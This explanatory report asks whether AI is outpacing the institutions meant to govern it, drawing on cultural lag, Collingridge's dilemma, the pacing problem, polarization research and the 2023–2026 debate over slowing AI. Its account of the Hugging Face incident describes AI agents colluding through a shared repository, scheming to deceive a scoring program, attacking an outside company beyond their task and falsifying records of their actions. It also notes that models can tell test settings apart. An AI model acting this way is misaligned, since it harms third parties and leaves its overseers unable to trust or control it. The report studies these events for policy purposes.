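# Whether AI is advancing faster than society can adapt, and how political polarization affects the debate over its pace

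## What it means for technology to outrun society

People who argue about the pace of artificial intelligence compare how fast AI systems improve with how fast laws, courts, schools, firms and habits change in response. Many people inside and outside the industry think AI is now getting dangerously far ahead. Others doubt the comparison, or accept it but oppose slowing down.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the companies that build them. A model's capability is what it can do in tests, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into actual use. Adaptation covers the changes in law, organizations, skills and habits that let a society use a technology and limit its harms. The adaptation gap is the difference between what AI can do and what institutions are prepared for.

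The worry itself is much older than AI, and its earlier versions already contain most of the difficulties.

### Cultural lag

In 1922 the American sociologist William F. Ogburn proposed that the parts of a culture change at different rates. Machines, factories, houses and raw materials, which he called material culture, tend to change first. The laws, customs and institutions that govern their use change later. Ogburn called the delay cultural lag, and he thought people were worse off during it than they had been before the change or would be once society had adapted.

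He wanted to measure the lag in years, and his main test was industrial accidents in the United States. Before mechanized industry, injuries at work were few, and letting workers sue negligent employers worked well enough. Machinery multiplied the injuries, while courts let employers avoid paying if the worker had accepted the ordinary risks of the job, had been partly careless, or had been hurt by a fellow worker's mistake. Workers' compensation, which pays injured employees almost automatically and without a lawsuit, eventually replaced this system. No state had such a law in force before 1910, but 42 of the 48 did by the end of 1921.

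Ogburn concluded from railway mileage, coal and iron output and the number of industrial workers that the country had needed compensation laws by some point between 1850 and 1870. He dated their arrival to about 1915, a lag of roughly half a century. He estimated that 300,000 men had died in industrial accidents from 1870 to 1910 by applying a later accident rate to those years.

Records show when this lag ended, but dating its start requires a judgment about when legislators should have acted. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a history of the idea, recounts that critics attacked cultural lag as subjective, and says the idea survived because it let social scientists take sides on public questions while appearing only to measure. Anyone who claims that AI has outrun the law must likewise judge what readiness would look like and when the law should have been ready.

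In Ogburn's example, Germany and Austria were industrializing too, but they passed workers' compensation laws in the 1880s, about thirty years before most American states. The length of a lag evidently depends on politics and legal tradition as well as on the technology.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Even if lags do harm, acting sooner is hard, for a reason David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. To avoid a technology's harms, people must know what they are while they can still change the technology. Early on they lack that knowledge, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*).

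Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with leaded fuel. Decades later everyone could see the problems, but by then too much else depended on the car. Technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. People come to depend on them too, and *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, stresses the groups that form around a technology and have an interest in keeping it.

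To keep technology controllable, Collingridge advised choosing technologies and policies whose mistakes would show up quickly and be easy to undo. Genus and Stirling note in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that later writers often take up this advice along with the dilemma. But they complain that these writers undervalue his other strategies, such as keeping several technical options open and preferring many small installations to a few huge ones.

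But flexibility costs money, and if prediction is truly impossible, nobody can tell how much of it is worth buying. As Croy points out, someone who could not foresee air pollution in 1908 could not have estimated the cost of monitoring it either. Croy argues that ignorance is usually less complete than this. The effects of the electric car in 1990, for example, were far easier to forecast than those of the first cars had been. On this view, most technologies spend a long time in a middle state, where people know enough to justify some precautions but too little to settle on one path.

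Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, applied the dilemma to AI by name in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He wrote that the exact form of the risks was unclear in 2023 and 2024 and that laws written in advance could easily have missed them, so his company favored rules requiring developers to disclose their safety tests. He now considers the risks clear enough for binding regulation. If he is right, uncertainty about the risks is no longer a good reason to wait, and the harder question is how entrenched AI has already become.

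### The pacing problem

The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than the law and institutions meant to govern it. The American legal scholar Gary Marchant described it at length in 2011, and he attributed the gap as much to the law as to the speed of invention.

Some laws are written as if circumstances won't change. In 1990 the US Congress amended the Clean Air Act to impose graduated requirements on states with too much ozone, and tied them to the ozone standard then in force. Under the same act, the Environmental Protection Agency had to review that standard every five years. When the agency changed it in 1997, the graduated requirements no longer made sense, and years of litigation and piecemeal fixes followed.

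Marchant also argued that institutions were losing the ability to correct such mistakes. Legislatures tend to take up a subject after a crisis and then leave it alone for years. Agencies must produce more and more analysis before issuing a rule. Courts follow precedent by design, and they are slow even when a case begins with recent events. In the antitrust case against Microsoft, appeal judges assessed conduct from six years earlier, in an industry that had since changed.

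Marchant's evidence is uneven. Much of it consists of experts on nanotechnology, genetics or the internet declaring that the law has fallen behind their own field. This shows that the complaint is common but gives little indication of how large the gap is. The complaint is also old. The Office of Technology Assessment, then an advisory body to Congress, was making it in 1986. An outdated law can also be too strict. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive that caused cancer in animals. Scientists soon learned that about half of all chemicals do so at very high doses, but Congress didn't update the ban until 1996. Marchant granted that delay sometimes helps, because a rule written too early can lock in an inferior technology.

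He saw two possible responses, slowing the technology or speeding up the law. He thought the first was highly unlikely, especially for technologies with economic or military value, and focused on the second. He suggested measures including laws that expire on a set date, scheduled reviews, specialist courts and independent commissions with power to adjust policy. The AI proposals of 2026 are unusual because they revive the idea of slowing the technology.

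The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma overlap, but they call for different remedies. A legislature able to pass a good law in a week would have solved Marchant's pacing problem, but in 1908 it would still have known nothing about leaded fuel. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst then at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, saw less of a difference. In *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), he called the dilemma "simply a restatement" of the pacing problem, with an added hint that governments should step in early.

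### A simple model of the gap

People who say that law always trails technology but always catches up are describing a different situation from a gap that grows without end. A simple arithmetic model shows the difference. The model is this report's own illustration, so its units are arbitrary and its numbers are not estimates.

Suppose AI capability rises by *g* units a year. Institutions respond to the gap they see, closing a fraction *k* of it each year, but they can never add more than *a* units of preparedness in a year. This ceiling stands for hard limits such as legislative time, or the number of people an agency can hire and train. Then:

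yearly change in the gap = *g* − (the smaller of *k* × gap and *a*)

When *g* is below the ceiling, the gap grows at first and then levels off. While it is small, institutions feel little pressure and close little of it. As it grows, they close more each year, until *k* × gap equals *g* and the gap stays constant at *g*/*k*. From then on, institutions are always ready for what AI could do 1/*k* years earlier. With *g* = 2 and *k* = 0.5, the gap settles at 4 units and the delay at two years.

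If institutions can adapt by at most 1.5 units a year, a gap that starts at zero grows just as it would without that limit for almost three years. Institutions hit the limit when the gap reaches 3 units. AI keeps adding 2 units a year, so the gap then widens by half a unit every year, indefinitely. An observer in the second year could not tell from the size of the gap whether institutions would hit a limit.

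| *g* | *k* | Ceiling *a* | Gap after ten years | Delay after ten years | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | none | 4.0 | 2 years | steady |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 6.6 | 3.3 years | widens by 0.5 a year |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2 years | steady |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 5.8 | 2.9 years | widens by 0.5 a year |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 2 years | steady |
| 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1 year | steady |

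Slowing AI lowers *g*, while better institutions raise *k*, the ceiling, or both. As the table shows, these changes have different effects. Halving *g* from 2 to 1 brings growth under the ceiling and leaves a gap of only 2 units, but institutions still run two years late because they respond to a smaller gap with less effort. Doubling *k* while the ceiling stays at 1.5 only delays the problem, because institutions that have reached the ceiling cannot adapt any faster.

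The model also gives a rough estimate of the effect of a temporary halt. If development stops for a year when the gap is 6.6, and institutions keep adapting as fast as they can, the gap falls to 5.1. When development resumes at the old rate, the gap takes three years to return to 6.6. If institutions adapt more slowly during the halt, the gap shrinks less, and if they stop adapting, it doesn't shrink at all.

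Real capability can't be reduced to one number, and many in the field think it grows exponentially. If so, it will eventually exceed any fixed ceiling, though the ceiling might also rise if governments use AI to speed up their own work. Someone who thinks that AI causes harm and benefit only when it is used would replace *g* with the rate at which its use spreads, which could be much lower. Measurements of the actual speeds exist, but none gives a single value for *g* or *k*.

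### Kinds of polarization

In this model, party conflict could lower *k*, if it makes legislators respond less readily to a problem, or lower the ceiling, if it reduces the number of laws they can pass. Whether it does either for AI depends partly on the kind of conflict. The word "polarization" covers several kinds, and most of the research on them is American.

Issue polarization means that the parties' supporters move toward opposite positions on a policy. Affective polarization is dislike and distrust of the other party's supporters, whatever the policy. Researchers often measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). According to *Affective Polarization in the American Public* (Druckman and Levy, 2021), Americans' average rating of the opposing side fell from 48 degrees in the 1970s to about 20 in recent years.

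Partisan sorting happens when opinions on separate issues line up with party, so that knowing one predicts the rest. In a country of 100 voters, half might want lower taxes and the other half strict rules on AI, with both groups spread evenly across two parties. Over time, voters who want strict rules move into one party and voters who want lower taxes move into the other. The country is still split 50 to 50 on each question, and nobody has adopted a more extreme view, but a voter's party now predicts their opinion on both taxes and AI. A poll would show the parties far apart on AI, but a single poll could not show whether people had changed their minds or changed their party.

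Sorting of this kind has clearly happened in the United States. Druckman and Levy report that the share of Americans whose party matched their ideology (liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans) rose from 39 percent in 1972 to 57 percent in 2012. The evidence that ordinary voters have moved to the extremes is much weaker. In *Putting the affect into affective polarisation*, Bakker and Lelkes (2024) conclude from earlier studies that the spread of opinion in the general public has stayed fairly stable. In *The Political Dynamics of Partisan Polarization*, however, Schmidt, Carmines and Sniderman (2025) argue that some but not all partisans have polarized across whole areas of policy, and that the two parties have done so unevenly.

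*I Disrespectfully Agree* (Mason, 2015) treats party membership as a social identity, closer to supporting a sports team than to choosing an investment. Using American election surveys, Mason found that when people's party and ideology line up, that identity grows stronger and they become more biased and angry toward the other side, even if their opinions are moderate. Mason described the result as a nation that "agrees on many things but is bitterly divided nonetheless." This may be the most important finding for a question like AI. Democrats and Republicans could agree on how fast AI should advance, and a bill could still fail because of which party proposed it.

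Leaders and voters can also polarize separately. Voting records in Congress show that each party has become more uniform and that the two have moved apart. According to the evidence Druckman and Levy review, they moved apart mainly because Republicans moved to the right. *Do Polarization Narratives Apply to Politics on the Periphery?*, a study of Atlantic Canada, likewise notes that research has found much stronger evidence of polarization among political elites than of a broad ideological split in the public. A divided Congress can therefore block a policy that most voters in both parties would accept.

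*Affective Polarization in Comparative and Longitudinal Perspective* finds that hostility between partisans has clearly risen among Americans as a whole, but that it has risen in only some other Western democracies. *Mass Polarization across Time and Space* estimates ideological and affective polarization separately for 92 countries over 49 years, so researchers can check whether the two rise and fall together.

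### The pacing debate from 2023 to 2026

In the AI debate, pacing means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities improve, without halting development. The first prominent demand was for a pause. Talk of pacing came later, much of it from people inside AI companies.

- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The labs did not stop.
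- October 2025: The same institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition on developing AI that far surpasses people at essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support.
- July 2026: More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.
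- September 2026: Amodei called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, as Axios recounted in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).
- November 2026: Amodei outlined legislation for frontier companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, while opposing a general pause.

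## The case for slowing AI down

People who want AI to advance more slowly rarely set out their whole argument in one place, but most of them rely on some part of this chain:

1. AI capabilities compound, so each improvement multiplies the last instead of merely adding to it.
2. AI systems now do part of the work of building better AI systems, which speeds up the compounding.
3. Scientific understanding of the models, safety work and law do not speed up to the same degree.
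4. Nobody can undo some of the failures that might result.
5. Therefore developers must limit how fast they improve AI.

The first four are claims about the world, while the fifth is a policy conclusion that some of the strongest advocates of the other four don't draw.

### Compounding and self-improvement

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse estimate the combined effect of three trends in AI development. The computing power used in notable training runs was growing about 4.5-fold a year. Better algorithms were cutting the computation needed for a given result to about a third each year. Improvements made after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools, were worth roughly another factor of three, by Anthropic's informal estimate. Multiplying the three gives about 40, though MacAskill and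 Moorhouse give the combined figure as "more than 30x" a year.

These figures measure inputs to AI, not its abilities, and the first is uncertain. Computing power plausibly grew between 1.5-fold and 11.8-fold a year from 2022 to 2024, which would put the combined figure between about 14 and about 106. Even the low end of that range is very fast growth.

Their argument about research depends on a difference in growth rates. The world's research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the total thinking that AI systems can do grows hundreds of times faster than the human total. The difference hardly matters while AI's share is tiny. Suppose, for illustration, that humans do 100 units of research and AI does 1, and that human effort grows 4 percent a year while AI's grows tenfold. Total research rises by 13 percent in the first year and 83 percent in the second, then more than quintuples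 in the third. The example assumes that AI can fully replace human researchers and that nothing else, such as slow experiments, slows the work.

In AI research, the process reinforces itself because AI does a growing share of the work of building better AI, which is called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's figures, summarized by Fudan University, provide some evidence of this. By May 2026, the company's Claude models had written over 80 percent of the code that went into its internal repositories, up from single digits before early 2025, and engineers were merging about eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024. The amount of code doesn't directly measure progress, but ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a more direct estimate from an outside group, which found that Anthropic was developing its systems twice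 as fast as the year before. That is a real acceleration, but far short of the runaway growth in the example.

### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate what such growth would do to institutions by imagining the century from 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, and the first atomic bomb test follows about 200 days later. Astronauts walk on the moon in 1929. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks."

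The danger comes from technology speeding up more than people's ability to think and respond. If everything sped up tenfold, including human thinking, only the dates would change. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the problem by imagining that technology keeps its historical pace but everyone is awake for just an hour and forty minutes a day. Rules also impose some delays. The US Food and Drug Administration must announce advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, and its meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out.

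Research would also speed up unevenly. Mathematics and computer science would advance quickly, while slow or costly experiments would still hold back drug development and particle physics. This weakens the argument somewhat, because institutions can use those delays to prepare.

MacAskill and Moorhouse rely on the premises that people and institutions lag and that some decisions are hard to reverse, but they explicitly do not argue that fast progress is worse than progress at an ordinary pace. They conclude that governments should prepare now. For instance, they propose spreading data centers and chip production across democratic countries so that no small group could seize control, and starting to design law for the rights of digital beings before it is needed. They also argue that society can't leave all of this to future superintelligent advisers, because some of the problems will arrive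 before those advisers do.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 experts under a mandate from governments that met at Bletchley in Britain in 2023, describes an "evidence dilemma." AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. A government that acts on thin evidence may adopt useless or harmful rules, but waiting may leave people exposed. This is close to Collingridge's dilemma, except that car regulators had decades to learn about exhaust fumes, while AI developers release new models every few months.

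The evidence is also becoming harder to collect. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, models can tell settings apart and adjust their behavior, which makes safety tests less reliable. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the report, called the gap between technological progress and effective safeguards "a critical challenge."

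The report therefore supports the premise that understanding lags, but its outlook on the speed of AI is less definite. According to the law firm Wiggin's summary, progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. The dilemma also does not settle what to do. A slowdown would give evidence time to accumulate between generations of models, but a government that ordered one would be acting on limited evidence.

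### Amodei in June 2026: test the models

Dario Amodei, the best-known advocate of slowing AI down, runs Anthropic, a company that sells frontier AI. Anthropic earns its money from its Claude models, competes with OpenAI and Google to build the most capable models, and began trading on the stock market in November 2026. Amodei therefore has direct knowledge of the technology and a large financial stake in how governments regulate it. Some opponents dismiss his proposals as regulatory capture, meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain.

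Amodei's view changed during 2026. In January, Amodei (2026) doubted in *The Adolescence of Technology* that society's institutions were mature enough for the power AI would give them. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree. He wrote that in four years models had gone from struggling with a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Congress can take several years to pass one law. He judged that even the new willingness to act was at least a year behind the technology.

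Yet he called for regulation rather than a slowdown. His model was the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. Qualified outsiders would test every AI model above a certain level of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model that failed, but only on those four grounds. He acknowledged that AI might soon resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and that stricter measures might then be necessary, but he didn't want them adopted before the evidence justified them.

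In June, Amodei recommended speeding up drug regulation rather than slowing AI down. Drug candidates typically take seven to eight years to pass through regulation, and he feared that a surge of AI-designed drugs would overwhelm the system. To move faster, he suggested, regulators might accept computer simulations in place of some experiments.

### The Hugging Face incident

One of the two things that changed his mind happened inside OpenAI the following month. The fullest outside account of it is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems.

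On July 8 OpenAI began testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and bring back a string of data as proof. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but these agents found traces of each other's activity in a shared software repository and used it as a message board.

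Roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files there. Within hours they worked out how to produce the proof without doing the tasks. They wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they had obtained it, so hundreds of them began working together on ways to deceive the program. In search of clues about how the scoring worked, they attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part, even though their written reasoning shows that they recognized the attack as outside their assignment. In about 7 percent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents also falsified small parts of the record of their actions.

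The incident is strong evidence that the agents could do more than their own developer had prepared for, but weaker evidence that AI has outpaced the law. Breaking into another company's computers was already illegal, and the immediate causes, a leaky repository and a batch of broken test questions, were engineering faults. The incident also wasn't irreversible, and Amodei himself notes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal.

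The investigation that followed bears more directly on institutions. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, sent three people to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, at the company's invitation. The investigators had more than a thousand extremely long transcripts and had to hand much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They also admit that fear of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting and editing. The ag1ents' campaign they were investigating lasted about five days, and their report came out 44 days after it ended.

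American air accident investigators can compel a company to hand over evidence, while METR depended on OpenAI's goodwill. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since said that independent investigators need to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data.

Slower progress might not have prevented any of this. Less capable agents would probably have achieved less, but OpenAI could have run the same faulty test a year later with the same result, unless someone had used the extra time to find the leak.

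### The employees' letter

OpenAI disclosed the attack on July 21. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, until then a leading advocate of rapid development, said the attack had forced the company to pause its model training. He later said developers might have to pace AI to allow "enough time for society to harden around some of these new capability levels."

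*Pacing the Frontier* appeared a week after the disclosure. The letter is a single sentence (Notebookcheck, *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*). The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence. By the time Willison (2026) wrote about it in early August, 1,324 people had signed.

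The AI workers who signed the open letter asked for less than many headlines suggested. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that ever became necessary. OpenAI's endorsement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, likewise places the need "at some point in the future."

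The letter is based on the premise that AI will speed up AI research, and on the practical point that rivals need time to arrange a slowdown they can all verify. Its support is impressive because the signatories work on the systems in question. But people could sign it while disagreeing completely about when to slow down or by how much.

### Amodei in September: slow the pace

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI down now. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also cited the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is his own forecast, and METR's findings about July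 neither confirm nor refute it.

He conceded that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense to him because there was no good way to use the extra time. He wrote that studying the weak models of that period to learn about dangerous ones was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers current models capable enough, and badly behaved enough, to teach researchers a great deal. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend). He added that the public also needs time to deliberate.

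The essay proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic immediately committed to this step. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to support some forms of agreement between competitors that are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

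### Amodei in November: a speed limit

In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the plan into an outline for American legislation. He again rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. Authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, he argued, the benefits are great, and companies can build AI safely if they take enough care. The outline has five principles, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes much of the detail:

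- **Risk assessment:** Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing:** Government agencies, or organizations that they license, would test the models.
- **Embedded evaluators:** The access that Anthropic granted voluntarily would become compulsory for every frontier company.
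- **A speed limit:** Companies would have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
- **Pacing the frontier:** By Lifland's account, Amodei favors blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The government could block internal training as well as public releases, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. In most cases, states could pass stricter laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also quotes him as saying that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the new law.

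The speed limit is the most original part of Amodei's proposal. Companies have used AI for small jobs in AI research for years, such as writing code to filter data. Eventually, a model might build its successor, and that successor the next, without any human understanding what they were doing. Amodei thinks that AI can't yet do this but may be able to soon. To separate the two kinds of use, he wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model for work that makes future models more capable. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. In the meantime, the company could study the new model or use it for safety research.

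Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment, less than a quarter of the minimum that its CEO, Amodei, recommended for everyone. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributed the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Anthropic also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the delay was mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

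Two attempts to estimate the effect of the waiting period appeared within days. The middle two columns of the table show estimates by Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and favors a full pause. The last column comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
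|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | not given | not given | 126 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | not given |

The delays can be longer than the wait because the rule applies again to each new model. They stay modest because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland estimates that the pause in pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since Anthropic's other research continues, though he suspects this estimate is a little low.

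The two sets of figures agree, but they aren't independent, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model of how AI might take off. Lifland also describes his results as highly uncertain. Still, four months is far short of the "year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September. To reach that, an agency would have to lengthen the wait considerably, or the other principles would have to provide most of the delay.

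### Slower AI or stronger institutions

Even if the first four premises are all true, it doesn't follow that AI must slow down, because people can also close the gap between the two speeds by making institutions adapt faster. In the simple model of the previous section, raising the institutions' limit from 1.5 to 2.5 units a year stopped the gap from growing, just as halving AI's speed did.

Several current proposals start with institutions. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* would have companies disclose how far they have automated their own research and how they manage the risks, because the law now requires them to reveal very little of this. IFP, a think tank in Washington, supports preparing but would slow AI only under certain conditions, such as if companies automated most of their AI research in a way that created serious risks. It warns that slowing down could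 postpone economic growth and cures for disease. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, also takes the harm of such delays seriously.

His own plan also depends on the institutions he criticizes as slow. If they are too slow to regulate AI, they may also be too slow to order a slowdown. Congress would have to pass the speed limit, and an agency would have to decide which models count as much stronger, license the testers and defend its decisions. Little of this system exists. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a similar proposal from OpenAI and concluded that most of what such a regime needs "has yet to be built," including ways to measure risk and organizations able to assess it.

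A defender of pacing can reply that a waiting period is simpler than most regulation. Lawmakers can require one without knowing which danger will come first, and companies can begin one before any law passes, as Anthropic did. It would also allow time to build the agencies and tests, although that time might go unused.

The case for slowing AI is strongest if progress keeps accelerating. In the model, if AI's yearly gain starts at 2 units and grows by 20 percent a year, it passes the improved limit of 2.5 in the third year. Institutions would then have to become 20 percent faster every year to keep up, and no legislature has done anything like that. If the gain stays at 2 units, one good round of reform is enough for institutions to keep up.

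The other reason to prefer slowing down is that some harm from AI could be irreversible. Institutions mostly improve by correcting their mistakes. American states replaced a failing system of accident lawsuits with workers' compensation decades late, but the country could still benefit from the change. After a permanent loss of control over AI, nobody could pass the corrective law. The argument depends heavily on this premise, which has the least direct evidence behind it because no such failure has happened. The attack on Hugging Face shows that agents can cooperate against their developer's wishes, but also that people can stop to investigate and make changes afterwards.

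Amodei and IFP therefore agree more than their language suggests. Both would accept a slowdown once AI is doing enough of AI research to create serious risks. Amodei thinks this stage began in the summer of 2026, while IFP wants to define the conditions for a slowdown before anyone acts on them.

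## The case that adoption, not capability, sets the pace

Amodei compares how fast AI models improve with how fast Congress acts. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would measure adoption instead. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argued that AI transforms society only as fast as people and organizations put it to use, and that this will take decades. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that it will probably spread much as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They don't mean that AI is minor, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

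If they are right, institutions that look hopelessly slow beside the newest model might still keep up well enough.

### From method to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages, each with its own speed limit. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion, in their sense, can also involve changes to company structures, norms and laws.

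Invention is the least constrained stage. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, though they mention some things that slow progress, such as the cost of computing and researchers' tendency to cluster around popular ideas. They say their conclusion would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast.

Innovation slows down when developers have to learn from the real world. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, played chess against itself and became better than any human within a few hours. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software lets them drive in more realistic conditions and the data from those drives improves the software further. But that loop took over two decades, because mistakes on the road are dangerous and developers could expand each round of testing only a little. Developers of less dangerous products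 face a milder version of the problem. Much of what an organization knows is in its employees' heads, so developers may have to learn it one industry, or even one company, at a time.

A company can offer a product to billions of people overnight, but those people still have to change how they work and learn where the product fails. Electricity did little for factory productivity for nearly 40 years, until owners redesigned whole factories around it. Narayanan told the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly that adoption works differently from capability because it depends on how fast people can change their behavior.

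On this view, test scores are a poor measure of how close AI is to changing a profession. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10 percent of candidates on the bar exam, but the exam emphasizes knowledge of the law, which language models are good at retrieving. Preparing a legal filing takes judgment, and it is much harder to grade because good lawyers disagree about strategy. *Lab vs. Life*, Second Thoughts' commentary on the essay, concludes that people have overestimated both what AI can do and how fast it is advancing. The claim about speed looks much weaker after the progress of 2026.

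### Why high-stakes uses spread slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier helped compile a list of about 50 applications that predict something about a person's future, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, to make a decision about that person. Most relied on simple statistical techniques that were decades old. They argue that safety is a major reason, because complex models can fail in ways that testing doesn't reveal.

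Their main example is a tool from Epic, an American supplier of hospital software, that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis, so in testing its predictions relied partly on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

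The example is a reason for hospitals to be slow to adopt such tools, but many hospitals were already using this one when outside researchers discovered how badly it worked.

Markets and regulators can supply the caution that individual buyers lack. Waymo expanded its self-driving car service conservatively and came out ahead, while Cruise moved more aggressively, lost its license and fell behind. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media went differently. It is easy to see which company's car crashed, but researchers still argue about what harm recommendation algorithms do, and regulators have been slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media. They leave out military AI, a large omission in an argument about how fast powerful institutions adopt dangerous technology.

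### What changed by November 2026

Nineteen months later, Kapoor and Narayanan founded a nonprofit called STABL with Rishi Bommasani, another AI researcher, to study what holds back AI's effects. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), which announced the nonprofit, sorts opinions by whether people take seriously AI's power to transform society and whether they take seriously the obstacles to that transformation.

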